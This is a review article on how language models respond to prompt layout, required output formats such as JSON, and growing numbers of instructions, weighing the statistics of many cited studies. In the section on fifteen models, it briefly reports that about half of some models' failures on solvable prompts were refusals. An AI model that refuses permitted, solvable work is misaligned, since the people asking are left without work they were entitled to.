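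Qin and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that they "found the internal root cause of prompt sensitivity", as they say in a summary for general readers. They never made low-order effects steadier inside a model to see whether its answers became steadier too. IPS is an average over all combinations, so any fall in it has to show up in some of them, and finding it in the low-order ones shows where the change is but not what causes it.

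The method's arithmetic may also explain why high-order effects stay unstable. The effect of two words combines four scores, while the effect of ten words combines 1,024. If each score had a small independent error, the error in the ten-word effect would be 16 times as large as the error in the two-word effect. High-order effects could then look unstable in a model of any size.

### What the score says about wrong answers

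Models with a lower IPS tend to change their answers less across layouts. This supports the idea that weaker models in a series change their answers more, but it doesn't show that more of their correct answers become wrong.

The score also depends on the probability of the correct letter rather than on a written response, much like the lenient scoring rule that Seleznyov and colleagues used. It therefore can't show whether larger models are steadier when they have to write their answers. In Seleznyov and colleagues' tests, larger models were not steadier under the strict rule.

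Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions in ARC and MMLU. Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama 2, and also tried paraphrases and reordered instructions. All four factors still lowered the score.

Long prompts are harder to analyze because the number of runs doubles with each added word. Thirteen words require 8,192 runs for each layout, and thirty would require more than a billion. For longer requests, the researchers merged some words into phrases and left uninformative ones visible in every run. Faster methods such as SPEX could help. SPEX handles about 1,000 words or other features with tens of thousands of runs, and its successor, *ProxySPEX*, needs about a tenth as many.

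All 50 models are open, and the largest dense ones have 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the strongest commercial systems. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and concluded that such models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones.

### A second account, based on a Taylor expansion

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look at a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt at each layer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its slope there. If a rewording moves the hidden state by Δh, the log probability of the correct answer changes by roughly the slope multiplied by Δh. To that approximation,

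|change in log probability| ≤ size of slope × size of Δh.

Equivalent prompts are guaranteed nearly the same probability only if this product is close to zero. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the slope shrinks in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grows from almost 0 to about 70, and the product rises. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled pictures of the same class together through most of its layers.

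They tested 11 models from four series, none larger than 4 billion parameters. Within each series, models with a higher product also tended to switch more often between right and wrong answers across 12 prompt templates. This is a more direct link to errors than IPS offers. But the product is only an upper limit on the change, so the actual change may be small even when the product is high. A linear approximation may also be inaccurate over a distance of 70.

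Unlike Qin and colleagues, Liu and Chu tested their explanation by intervening in the model. They copied the hidden state produced by one prompt into the model's processing of an equivalent prompt. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, the average difference in log probability between the prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, and three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This shows that the difference between prompts passes through the hidden state. Some reduction was almost certain, though, because the copied state also contains whatever the model has already computed about the answer. The intervention also doesn't show why model size would matter.

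The results on model size are more limited. In the two smaller Qwen 1.5 models, replacing a word late in the template changed the hidden state more than replacing an early one, while the opposite was true in the largest. The older GPT-2 and Pythia series showed no such shift with size.

The two accounts also differ on whether distances between hidden states are informative. Qin and colleagues compared these states under different layouts in 15 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The states were more similar in the base model in 8 pairs, although IPS favoured the tuned version in 14. Qin and colleagues concluded that such distances are too coarse to measure sensitivity, but Liu and Chu's explanation depends on them.

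## Answering in JSON while solving a hard problem

The *format penalty* is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a set format such as JSON instead of free text. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such requirements harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally harm it more. Researchers have since found large penalties in some models and none in others, and less accurate models don't always lose more.

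### Early results on school math

Tam and colleagues gave their models grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark and averaged each result over prompts with slightly different wording. Some prompts specified only JSON output. Others also included a *schema*, a description of the required output fields, in this case one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The last column below gives the share of JSON answers that a program could not read.

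| Model | Free text | JSON | JSON with schema | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

The most accurate model lost almost nothing, but the next most accurate lost 63 points. Unreadable answers could account for nearly all of that loss and much of Llama 3's, but not for GPT-3.5's 27-point loss.

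The order of the fields also matters. In another task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. In OpenAI's JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 always put the answer before the reasoning, so it had to answer before working anything out. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

### GPT-4o on eight tasks

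Will Kurt repeated these tests and found that structured output improved the results. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that Kurt blamed the disagreement on prompts that weren't comparable between formats. They therefore wrote one template, with a part for reasoning and a part for the answer, and converted it to JSON, XML and YAML. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks under five instructions, such as to act as a detective or a chef, and tested whether the format and the instruction each changed its accuracy.

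The paper reports no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, but these are only 24 comparisons (eight tasks and three formats), each counted once at the 5% significance level and again at the 10% level. Format had an effect in two comparisons at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. One of those three effects was a gain, with YAML raising accuracy at joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

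But a penalty would have been hard to detect on most of these tasks. In free text, GPT-4o scored between 89% and 99% on four of them. On two others it scored about as well as guessing would: 48% on yes-or-no questions about credit decisions and 25% on multiple-choice questions about computer networks. The network test had only 40 questions, so even an 8-point gain with JSON wasn't significant. The result is therefore weak evidence about how JSON affects GPT-4o on problems that are hard for it but solvable.

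Yuan and colleagues also tested four small open models and found that the format or instructions had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios. GPT-oss-20B, the largest of the four, was the steadiest. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was steadier than GPT-4o. These results fit the idea that weaker models suffer more, but on some tasks the small models produced successful output less than 50% of the time, so invalid answers may again explain part of the effect.

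### Six open models and four commercial ones

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, used harder problems: competition math from MATH-500, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The models could write up to 8,192 tokens, and the schemas were simple. The table gives the average change across the three benchmarks when the prompt asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

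| Model | Access | Free text | Change with format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Open | 42.9% | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Open | 56.2% | −4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Open | 62.5% | −6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 67.1% | −5.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Open | 67.7% | −3.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Open | 72.7% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | Commercial | 61.9% | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Commercial | 70.8% | +2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Commercial | 72.9% | +2.5 |
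| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Commercial | 78.6% | +1.2 |

All six open models lost accuracy, while the three newer commercial ones gained slightly. The larger Qwen3 and OLMo models lost less than the smaller ones, but not on every task. Size made little difference on MATH-500, where the average penalty was 5.7 points for the smaller Qwen3 and 5.4 for the larger, and 4.5 for the smaller OLMo and 4.3 for the larger. Much of the larger OLMo's advantage came from the logic puzzles, where 16% of its free-text responses were guesses with no reasoning. A required reasoning field prevented such guesses. Size mattered more in a writing test that required LaTeX, where an AI judge's quality ratings fell by 13.7 points for the smaller Qwen3 and 6.8 for the larger.

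Capability alone doesn't explain the difference between open and commercial models either. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano belong to the same cheap tier, yet GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points and the newer GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether training on structured output, other training or greater capability made the difference. Training can make a model less sensitive to question format, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, though they didn't test JSON. They trained the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 on the same questions in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open form. The share of test questions it could answer in all four forms rose from 12% to 20%, while training on multiple-choice questions alone barely helped.

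Training can also make a model robust to only some formats. *Constrained decoding* blocks any token that would break the required format. When Lee and colleagues used it to force GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points. It often wrote only a placeholder saying that it would proceed to solve the problem. With one of the XML prompts, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

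Such collapses were unusual. In the open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Constrained decoding lowered it by only another 1.6 points while raising the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, so most of the loss didn't come from broken formatting. Schall and de Melo compared 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that base models often gained from constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models frequently did worse on tasks that require generating text. Qin and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models steadier when the layout of a question changed, so it may help models read different formats without helping them write in those formats.

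Part of the apparent penalty came from the scoring. The first program that Lee and colleagues used to score MATH-500 missed many correct answers surrounded by formatting marks, and the measured loss averaged 10.1 points. When a language model compared the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

### Fan's four models and four prompts

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the penalty depends on *headroom*, the gap between what a task requires and the most a model can do. On this view, a model with plenty of headroom can fill in a schema while solving a problem, but one near its limit can't do both well. Fan tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5, and two older ones from OpenAI, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

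The main test used 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the most difficult level of a set of competition problems. Each model received them with four prompts:

- a short prompt of 82 characters, which asked the model to think step by step and give a number;
- a JSON prompt of 1,774 characters, whose schema asked for a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, the known values, a strategy, each step with its inputs, result and a check, and the final answer;
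- an XML prompt with equivalent fields;
- a detailed prose prompt, which asked for the same content under headings in ordinary text.

The prose prompt is meant to separate the effect of the format from the effect of having to write so much extra material. The table shows accuracy on MATH-Hard, averaged over three runs, except for GPT-4o with XML, which Fan ran once.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
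|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

JSON lowered Haiku's accuracy by 36.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 28.0. The extra content accounted for 8 or 9 points of each drop, since both models lost that much with detailed prose. On the easier GSM8K problems, where all four models scored at least 90% with the short prompt, JSON changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in either direction.

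In both pairs, the cheaper model lost more accuracy, so the weaker model lost more if release tier reflects capability. But accuracy with the short prompt doesn't predict the size of the loss. Haiku and Sonnet started less than a point apart, yet Haiku lost more. GPT-4o started below GPT-4o mini but lost less than half as much.

### Short and long schemas

Fan then varied the schema. The light version had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, the medium version split the reasoning into steps, and the heavy version was the 1,774-character prompt from the main test. These runs were separate from the main test, so the step-by-step scores differ slightly from those above.

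| Model | Step by step | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The light schema lowered no model's score by more than a point, so JSON's braces and quotation marks don't explain the added difficulty. The heavy schema is longer, has more fields and is more deeply nested than the light one, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The results also explain why Lee and colleagues found no penalty for Haiku 4.5 on competition math. Their schema was closer to Fan's light one, and they allowed four times as many tokens.

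Fan also tried a schema with only an answer field. GPT-4o fell to 17%, presumably because the prompt left no place for reasoning, while GPT-4o mini still scored 53.7% and Haiku 89.7%. GPT-4o mini and Haiku may have written out some reasoning despite the instruction to reply only with JSON. If so, the model that followed the instruction more closely did worse, much as *Promptception* suggested for commercial models.

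### Cut-off answers

The heavy schema makes responses longer, and in the main test Fan limited them to 2,048 tokens. Haiku reached this limit on 49% of the problems with JSON and never with the short prompt. Of its 49 cut-off responses, 45 were wrong, which accounts for almost all of the roughly 47 problems it got wrong with JSON.

Raising the limit removed most of the penalty:

| Prompt | Token limit | Cut off | Accuracy | Loss |
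|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% | – |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% | 36.2 |
| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% | 7.0 |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% | 4.7 |

Fan reports no parsing failures and concludes that all the differences reflect real errors of reasoning. But when a response wasn't readable JSON, the scoring program took the last number in it as the answer, so a half-finished solution still produced an answer, usually a wrong one. Fan also classified 20 of Haiku's 35 errors as omitted reasoning, on the view that the model stopped its derivation early to fill in the other fields. Many of those 35 responses had probably run out of tokens.

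The token limit also helps explain why Haiku and Sonnet started level but finished so far apart. On 77 problems that both solved with the short prompt, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Fan interprets this as a sign that Sonnet has more spare capacity. It also means that Haiku reaches any token limit sooner, regardless of its math ability.

Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's results. The model never reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 only changed its accuracy from 34% to 36%. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the math for the same limited capacity, but raising the limit doesn't test this directly. The schema may instead lead the model to use a worse method, such as dividing the work into many short steps that each need a result. GPT-4o mini's responses were slightly longer with the heavy schema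 than in free text (852 tokens compared with 752), but they also had to include field names, units and checks, so less of the text may have gone into solving the problem.

A stricter interface lowered the score even more. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a function call, a structured message meant for another program, the model wrote no separate reasoning and scored 10%. When the function call was optional, the model used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%, close to its result in free text.

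### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, separating them should help. Fan asked the models to solve each problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON in the same response. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once and 89.0% with the short prompt. This recovered about 80% of the loss:

(82.0 − 54.3) / (89.0 − 54.3) ≈ 0.80.

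GPT-4o mini recovered 87% of its loss. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, compared with 53.0% with the short prompt, perhaps because the two-part instructions helped it organize its work.

But this test changed the schema as well as the order. The final JSON had only three main fields, much like the medium schema. Haiku lost no points with the medium schema even when it reasoned and formatted at the same time, so the simpler schema could explain its whole recovery. Reasoning first seems to have helped GPT-4o mini, which lost 11.9 points with the medium schema but only 2.9 in this test.

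Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test. Their models first answered in free text without being told that a format would follow, and a second request then asked for the same format as before. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Letting the models reason in a hidden scratchpad also removed most of the penalty. When both the free-text and the formatted answers followed such reasoning, no model's average loss across the formats exceeded about 3 points on any of the three benchmarks. But the loss from writing in LaTeX stayed large or grew even with the scratchpad.

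### Are the strongest models immune?

Fan found that recent commercial models can still lose accuracy when they answer in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7, from a tier above Sonnet, solved 96.2% of 133 problems from AIME, a math competition for high-school students, when it answered in free text, but 91.0% when it answered in JSON.

The evidence for this drop is weak, because only 13 verdicts changed. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

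2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.092.

The numbers in brackets count the ways 13 changes could include zero, one, two or three improvements. On 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, Opus lost 4.0 points, with 17 changes for the worse and 9 for the better (p = 0.169). Combining the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. Adding a third test, on problems from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), raises p to 0.17. A small penalty for Opus is plausible, but these tests don't establish it.

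The Sonnet results are a bigger problem for the headroom hypothesis. Fan later reran the heavy schema and got 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while the step-by-step, light and medium conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic served the model through its API, and kept the original figure in the table. The heavy schema is also the JSON prompt from the main test, so the claim that Sonnet can handle that prompt without losing much accuracy depends on a result that did not replicate.

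Even if Fan is right about the cause, users would still have seen a format penalty of about 30 points if the change in the service affected only the heavy schema. Sonnet would then have lost almost as much as Haiku did under the 2,048-token limit. Unless we know how many of the later responses the limit cut off, it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned worse or just wrote more.

### Does the penalty peak near a model's limit?

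Fan proposes that formatting penalties are small on easy tasks, largest near the limit of what a model can do, and absent on tasks far beyond it. A model that can do a task easily can also handle the extra work of formatting, and one that fails anyway has few correct answers to lose. Some of this pattern would appear in any test scored in percentage points, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100, and converting the losses to log-odds can change which model seems to suffer more.

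Fan tested the link with capability using a regression on 4,772 answers from the four models on four hard benchmarks. For each benchmark, Fan measured a model's capability by its free-text accuracy on the other hard benchmarks, so that the same score wasn't used to measure both capability and the effect of JSON. JSON lowered the chance of a correct answer more in less capable models (p = 0.004). This supports a general link between lower capability and a larger penalty, but it comes from only four models. The regression also tests for a steady trend, while the hypothesis predicts that the penalty rises and then falls as capability increases.

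The results for GPT-4o mini, which lost accuracy on every benchmark, give a rough idea of the shape:

| Benchmark | Step by step | Change with JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.0% | −4.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.0% | −24.0 |
| Logical deduction | 79.0% | −8.0 |
| MATH-Hard | 62.3% | −28.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.3% | −19.3 |

The smallest loss is on the easiest task, as the hypothesis predicts, but the losses on the other tasks don't form a clear peak. The model lost three times as much on tracking objects as on logical deduction, although it was better at tracking objects to begin with. The kind of work a task requires may matter as much as its difficulty. For example, JSON raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on the law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but lowered it by 13 points on the physics questions. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helps with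 law, while physics needs a continuous derivation.

Fan also advises that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it. But both OLMo models that Lee and colleagues tested scored above 90% on MATH-500 and still lost more than 4 points on average. Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on AIME, which should count as easy for it under this rule, yet Fan treats the same result as evidence of a penalty near the model's limit.

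Some evidence suggests that the penalty disappears on tasks that are too hard. SmolLM3 scored 23% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and its accuracy rose slightly in all four formats. On 500 math problems from HLE, Opus 4.7 scored 28.8% in free text and lost only 0.2 points with JSON. But 41 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. That is a flip rate of 16%, compared with 10% on AIME, so the answers were less stable on HLE even though the penalty had disappeared there.

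## Adding more instructions to one prompt

Fan's heavy JSON schema is in effect a list of instructions, since each field adds a requirement. Other researchers have varied the number of instructions directly. They give a model a writing task with k instructions, check whether the response follows each one, and then increase k.

Studies score responses in one of two ways. The *share-met rate* is the average share of the k instructions in a prompt that a response follows, and the *all-met rate* is the share of responses that follow all k. A response that follows nine of ten instructions counts as 90% in the share-met rate and 0% in the all-met rate. The all-met rate is closer to what many users need, because a report that breaks one rule may be unusable. But it magnifies small differences between models, so it is a poor test of whether weaker models are more sensitive to added instructions.

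### How small differences compound

Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability p, and that failing one instruction doesn't affect its chance of failing another. It then follows all k with probability pᵏ. For two models that follow single instructions 99% and 95% of the time, ten instructions give

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The gap has grown from 4 points to 30. With 40 instructions, the stronger model meets all of them 67% of the time and the weaker model 13%, and this gap of 54 points is about as wide as it gets. With 160 instructions, the rates are 20% and almost zero. A graph would show the weaker model's rate falling sharply first, even though adding instructions made neither model worse at following any single one.

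The better test is therefore whether p falls as k grows, and whether it falls faster in weaker models. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), one of the earlier experiments reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), gave models up to ten instructions at once. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions when it received one at a time and 85% when it received ten. The share of its responses that met every instruction fell from 94% to 21%. If p had stayed at 94%, compounding alone would have lowered that share to 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54%, so compounding accounts for 40 of the 73 points lost. The drop in p explains roughly the other 33, since 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%.

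### When the task itself becomes harder

Some instructions are harder to follow than others, so p can fall because the tester added hard ones, not only because the model is losing track of its instructions. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o always included a title when asked, but hit an exact character count only 62% of the time.

Instructions can also interfere with each other. In one experiment that Kutomanov cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when this was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. All six rules apply to the same program, so each one leaves fewer ways to satisfy the rest. Kutomanov argues that we can't tell from such data how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from the harder combined task.

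Kutomanov's test gives the model a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. No replacement affects any other, so a longer list adds work without making any single replacement harder. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov tested no other model, so we can't yet compare weak and strong models on this test.

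### Instructions in separate parts of a document

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found the clearest evidence that weaker models suffer more. The models they tested drafted documents from an outline, and each instruction applied to one section. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. This let the researchers keep one section's instructions the same while adding more elsewhere in the document. They used four levels of instruction density, from "few" to "numerous", and estimated how much each step up changed the share of a section's instructions that a model followed.

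The table shows 12 of the 14 models for which they report this change. The average score covers all documents with an outline.

| Model | Average score | Change per step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | −1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | −1.7 |
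| GPT-5.4 nano | 60% | −2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | −3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | −4.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | −5.5 |

The five steepest declines all belong to small or cheap models. Compounding can't explain this, because the measure is the share of instructions met. But a lower average doesn't always come with a steeper decline. Sonnet 4.6 declined slightly less than GPT-5.5 despite a much lower average, and the two nano models have almost the same average but very different slopes. The slopes also have no error margins, and some are probably imprecise. For instance, Fable 5 lost 3.5 points per step in short documents and nothing in long ones.

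Percentage points may also exaggerate the difference between the models. On short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 97% at the lowest density to 93% at the highest, while GPT-5 nano's fell from 71% to 47%. In log-odds, these drops are nearly equal, at 0.9 and 1.0. But GPT-5 nano had already lost much of its score by the lowest density. When Goldstein and colleagues grouped documents by their total number of instructions, both models scored close to 100% with the fewest instructions. With the most, GPT-5 nano scored between 20% and 50% and GPT-5.5 stayed above 70%, so most of the gap between them appeared as the number of instructions grew.

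GPT-5 nano declined most steeply when the added instructions concerned content, tables or lists. Another language model had to judge whether responses followed these instructions. Human annotators checked 305 responses and rejected 78, but the judge accepted 45 of those 78, so the scores probably miss some failures.

The difference between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.5 disappeared when there was no outline and every instruction applied to the whole document. Both averaged 71%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 66%. These prompts had at most ten instructions. Having fewer instructions to follow might explain why GPT-5 nano did better on them than on outlined documents, but not why GPT-5.5 did so much worse. Some of the instructions may have conflicted, since the program that generates the prompts doesn't check for this. A conflict that applies to the whole text would lower even the best model's score.

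### Fifteen models with up to 12 instructions

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used short writing tasks in which all instructions applied to the same text. There were 36 types of instruction, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter, and a program checked every one. Averaged over 15 models, the share-met rate declined smoothly:

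share met ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Each added instruction reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight instructions, models followed 41% of them on average but all eight only 6% of the time.

Vasileva concludes that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six instructions. The all-met rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven instructions, and for 12 of the 15 models this happened at three or fewer. Compounding alone can produce such drops. A model that followed 90% of its instructions, however many it was given, would also fall below 50% at seven, and one that followed 70% would do so at two. The share-met rates, which the table gives for nine of the models, are more informative about sensitivity. The decay factor, which Vasileva estimated from prompts with up to eight instructions, is the fraction of the rate that remains after each added instruction.

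| Model | 1 instruction | 6 | 12 | Decay factor | All-met rate below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 85.8% | 53.0% | 0.973 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 78.0% | 37.2% | 0.977 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 45.9% | 17.9% | 0.863 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 0.943 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 0.721 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 40.1% | 14.4% | 0.859 | 3 |
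| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 36.1% | 15.3% | 0.869 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 47.3% | 37.3% | 0.947 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 0.953 | 2 |

In these results, weaker models don't decline faster as instructions are added. The two Llama models differ nearly sixfold in size, but their decay factors are almost the same. The cheaper Gemini Flash-Lite declined much less than Gemini Pro.

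The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking, as it does for the two Gemini models. Over all prompts, Pro had the higher all-met rate (39% against 24%), but Flash-Lite had the higher share-met rate (57% against 42%). This can happen when a model's failures cluster, so that it follows either all the instructions or very few. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent, but they cluster somewhat even in GPT-5.5. With six instructions, its share-met rate of 85.8% would give an all-met rate of 40% if failures were independent, but the actual rate was at least 50%.

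Some of the steep declines may have little to do with following instructions. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable prompts were refusals, while the Llama models almost never refused. Output limits also affected the results, as they did for Haiku in Fan's experiment. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. In a follow-up test, a higher limit also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's decay factor from 0.73 to 0.88.

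The kind of instruction may explain why weak models level off. Success rates for structural instructions, such as an exact number of sentences, fell about twice as fast as those for instructions about particular words or letters. Bans on a single word kept 89% of their success rate when a prompt had eight or more instructions. A response can obey such a ban by accident, so even a model that ignores its instructions gets some points, and its score has less room to fall.

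### Ten to 160 rules in four formats

Eliav (2026) tested longer lists of rules in *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint. Five models wrote a short essay with 10 to 160 rules to follow, and a program checked the results. Five of the rules were always the same, including a word range, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words.

With 80 rules, the all-met rate was at or near zero for every model, so comparing weak and strong models at that length would show no difference. With fewer rules, the all-met rate A gives a rough estimate of the success rate per rule, p ≈ A^(1/k), where k is the number of rules and failures are assumed to be independent. The last three columns below use this formula.

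| Model | All met, 10 rules | 20 | 40 | Per rule, 10 rules | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 94.3% |

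Between 10 and 40 rules, Sonnet's all-met rate fell by 70 points and Haiku's by 73, but their estimated rates per rule fell by only 3 or 4 points, Haiku's slightly more than Sonnet's. The per-rule estimate for Qwen 27B, which did worst with ten rules, barely changed. But the mix of rules also changes, so this isn't strong evidence that Qwen handles longer lists well. The five fixed rules, which Eliav considers harder, make up half of a ten-rule list and an eighth of a 40-rule list. The average rule therefore gets easier as the list grows, which could hide a real decline, especially in a model that does poorly on the fixed rules.

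Eliav also presented the rules as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. For four of the five models, switching from plain text to another format changed the share of rules met by no more than about 2.5 points at 40 and 80 rules. The fifth, Gemini Flash, lost 18 points with prose at 40 rules, even though it had the highest rate of meeting all 40 rules. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its internal checking of the rules.

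A separate experiment used the same four formats but varied the amount of background text in the prompt. The five models answered questions about a fictional reference work of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, all of them recalled facts almost perfectly in every format. At 128,000, Haiku's accuracy was 38% with plain text and between 82% and 87% with the other formats. Sonnet's accuracy varied by 12 points across formats at 256,000 tokens and by 20 at 512,000. The prompts didn't include the long lists of rules, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of more text and more rules add up.

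Eliav suggests that format matters more as a model approaches its practical limit, which resembles Fan's headroom hypothesis. But part of Sonnet's gap comes from declining to answer, since three quarters of its responses marked wrong with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had too little information.

### Hundreds of instructions

The number of instructions also affects which model appears to decline faster. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that asks models to include between 10 and 500 specified words in a business report. It measures the share of the words included, because with so many instructions the rate of including every word would be useless. When given 500 words to include, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

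Accuracy declined in three patterns. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest losses at the start. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined roughly linearly. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped quickly. A test that stopped before that threshold would make the reasoning models look far less sensitive than GPT-4o. A test that started there could suggest the opposite, because most of GPT-4o's decline would already have happened.

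Reasoning doesn't protect every model in this way. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on writing marketing emails, reviews and similar texts with 1 to 20 instructions. Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, did best with up to about six instructions. Above 15, nearly all the models got worse, especially Qwen3 8B and another small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 8B. The researchers ran both in a compressed form, with about four bits per parameter, which may have made them less reliable. The smallest Llama model tested also has 8 billion parameters, but it ran on different software, so comparing it with these two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

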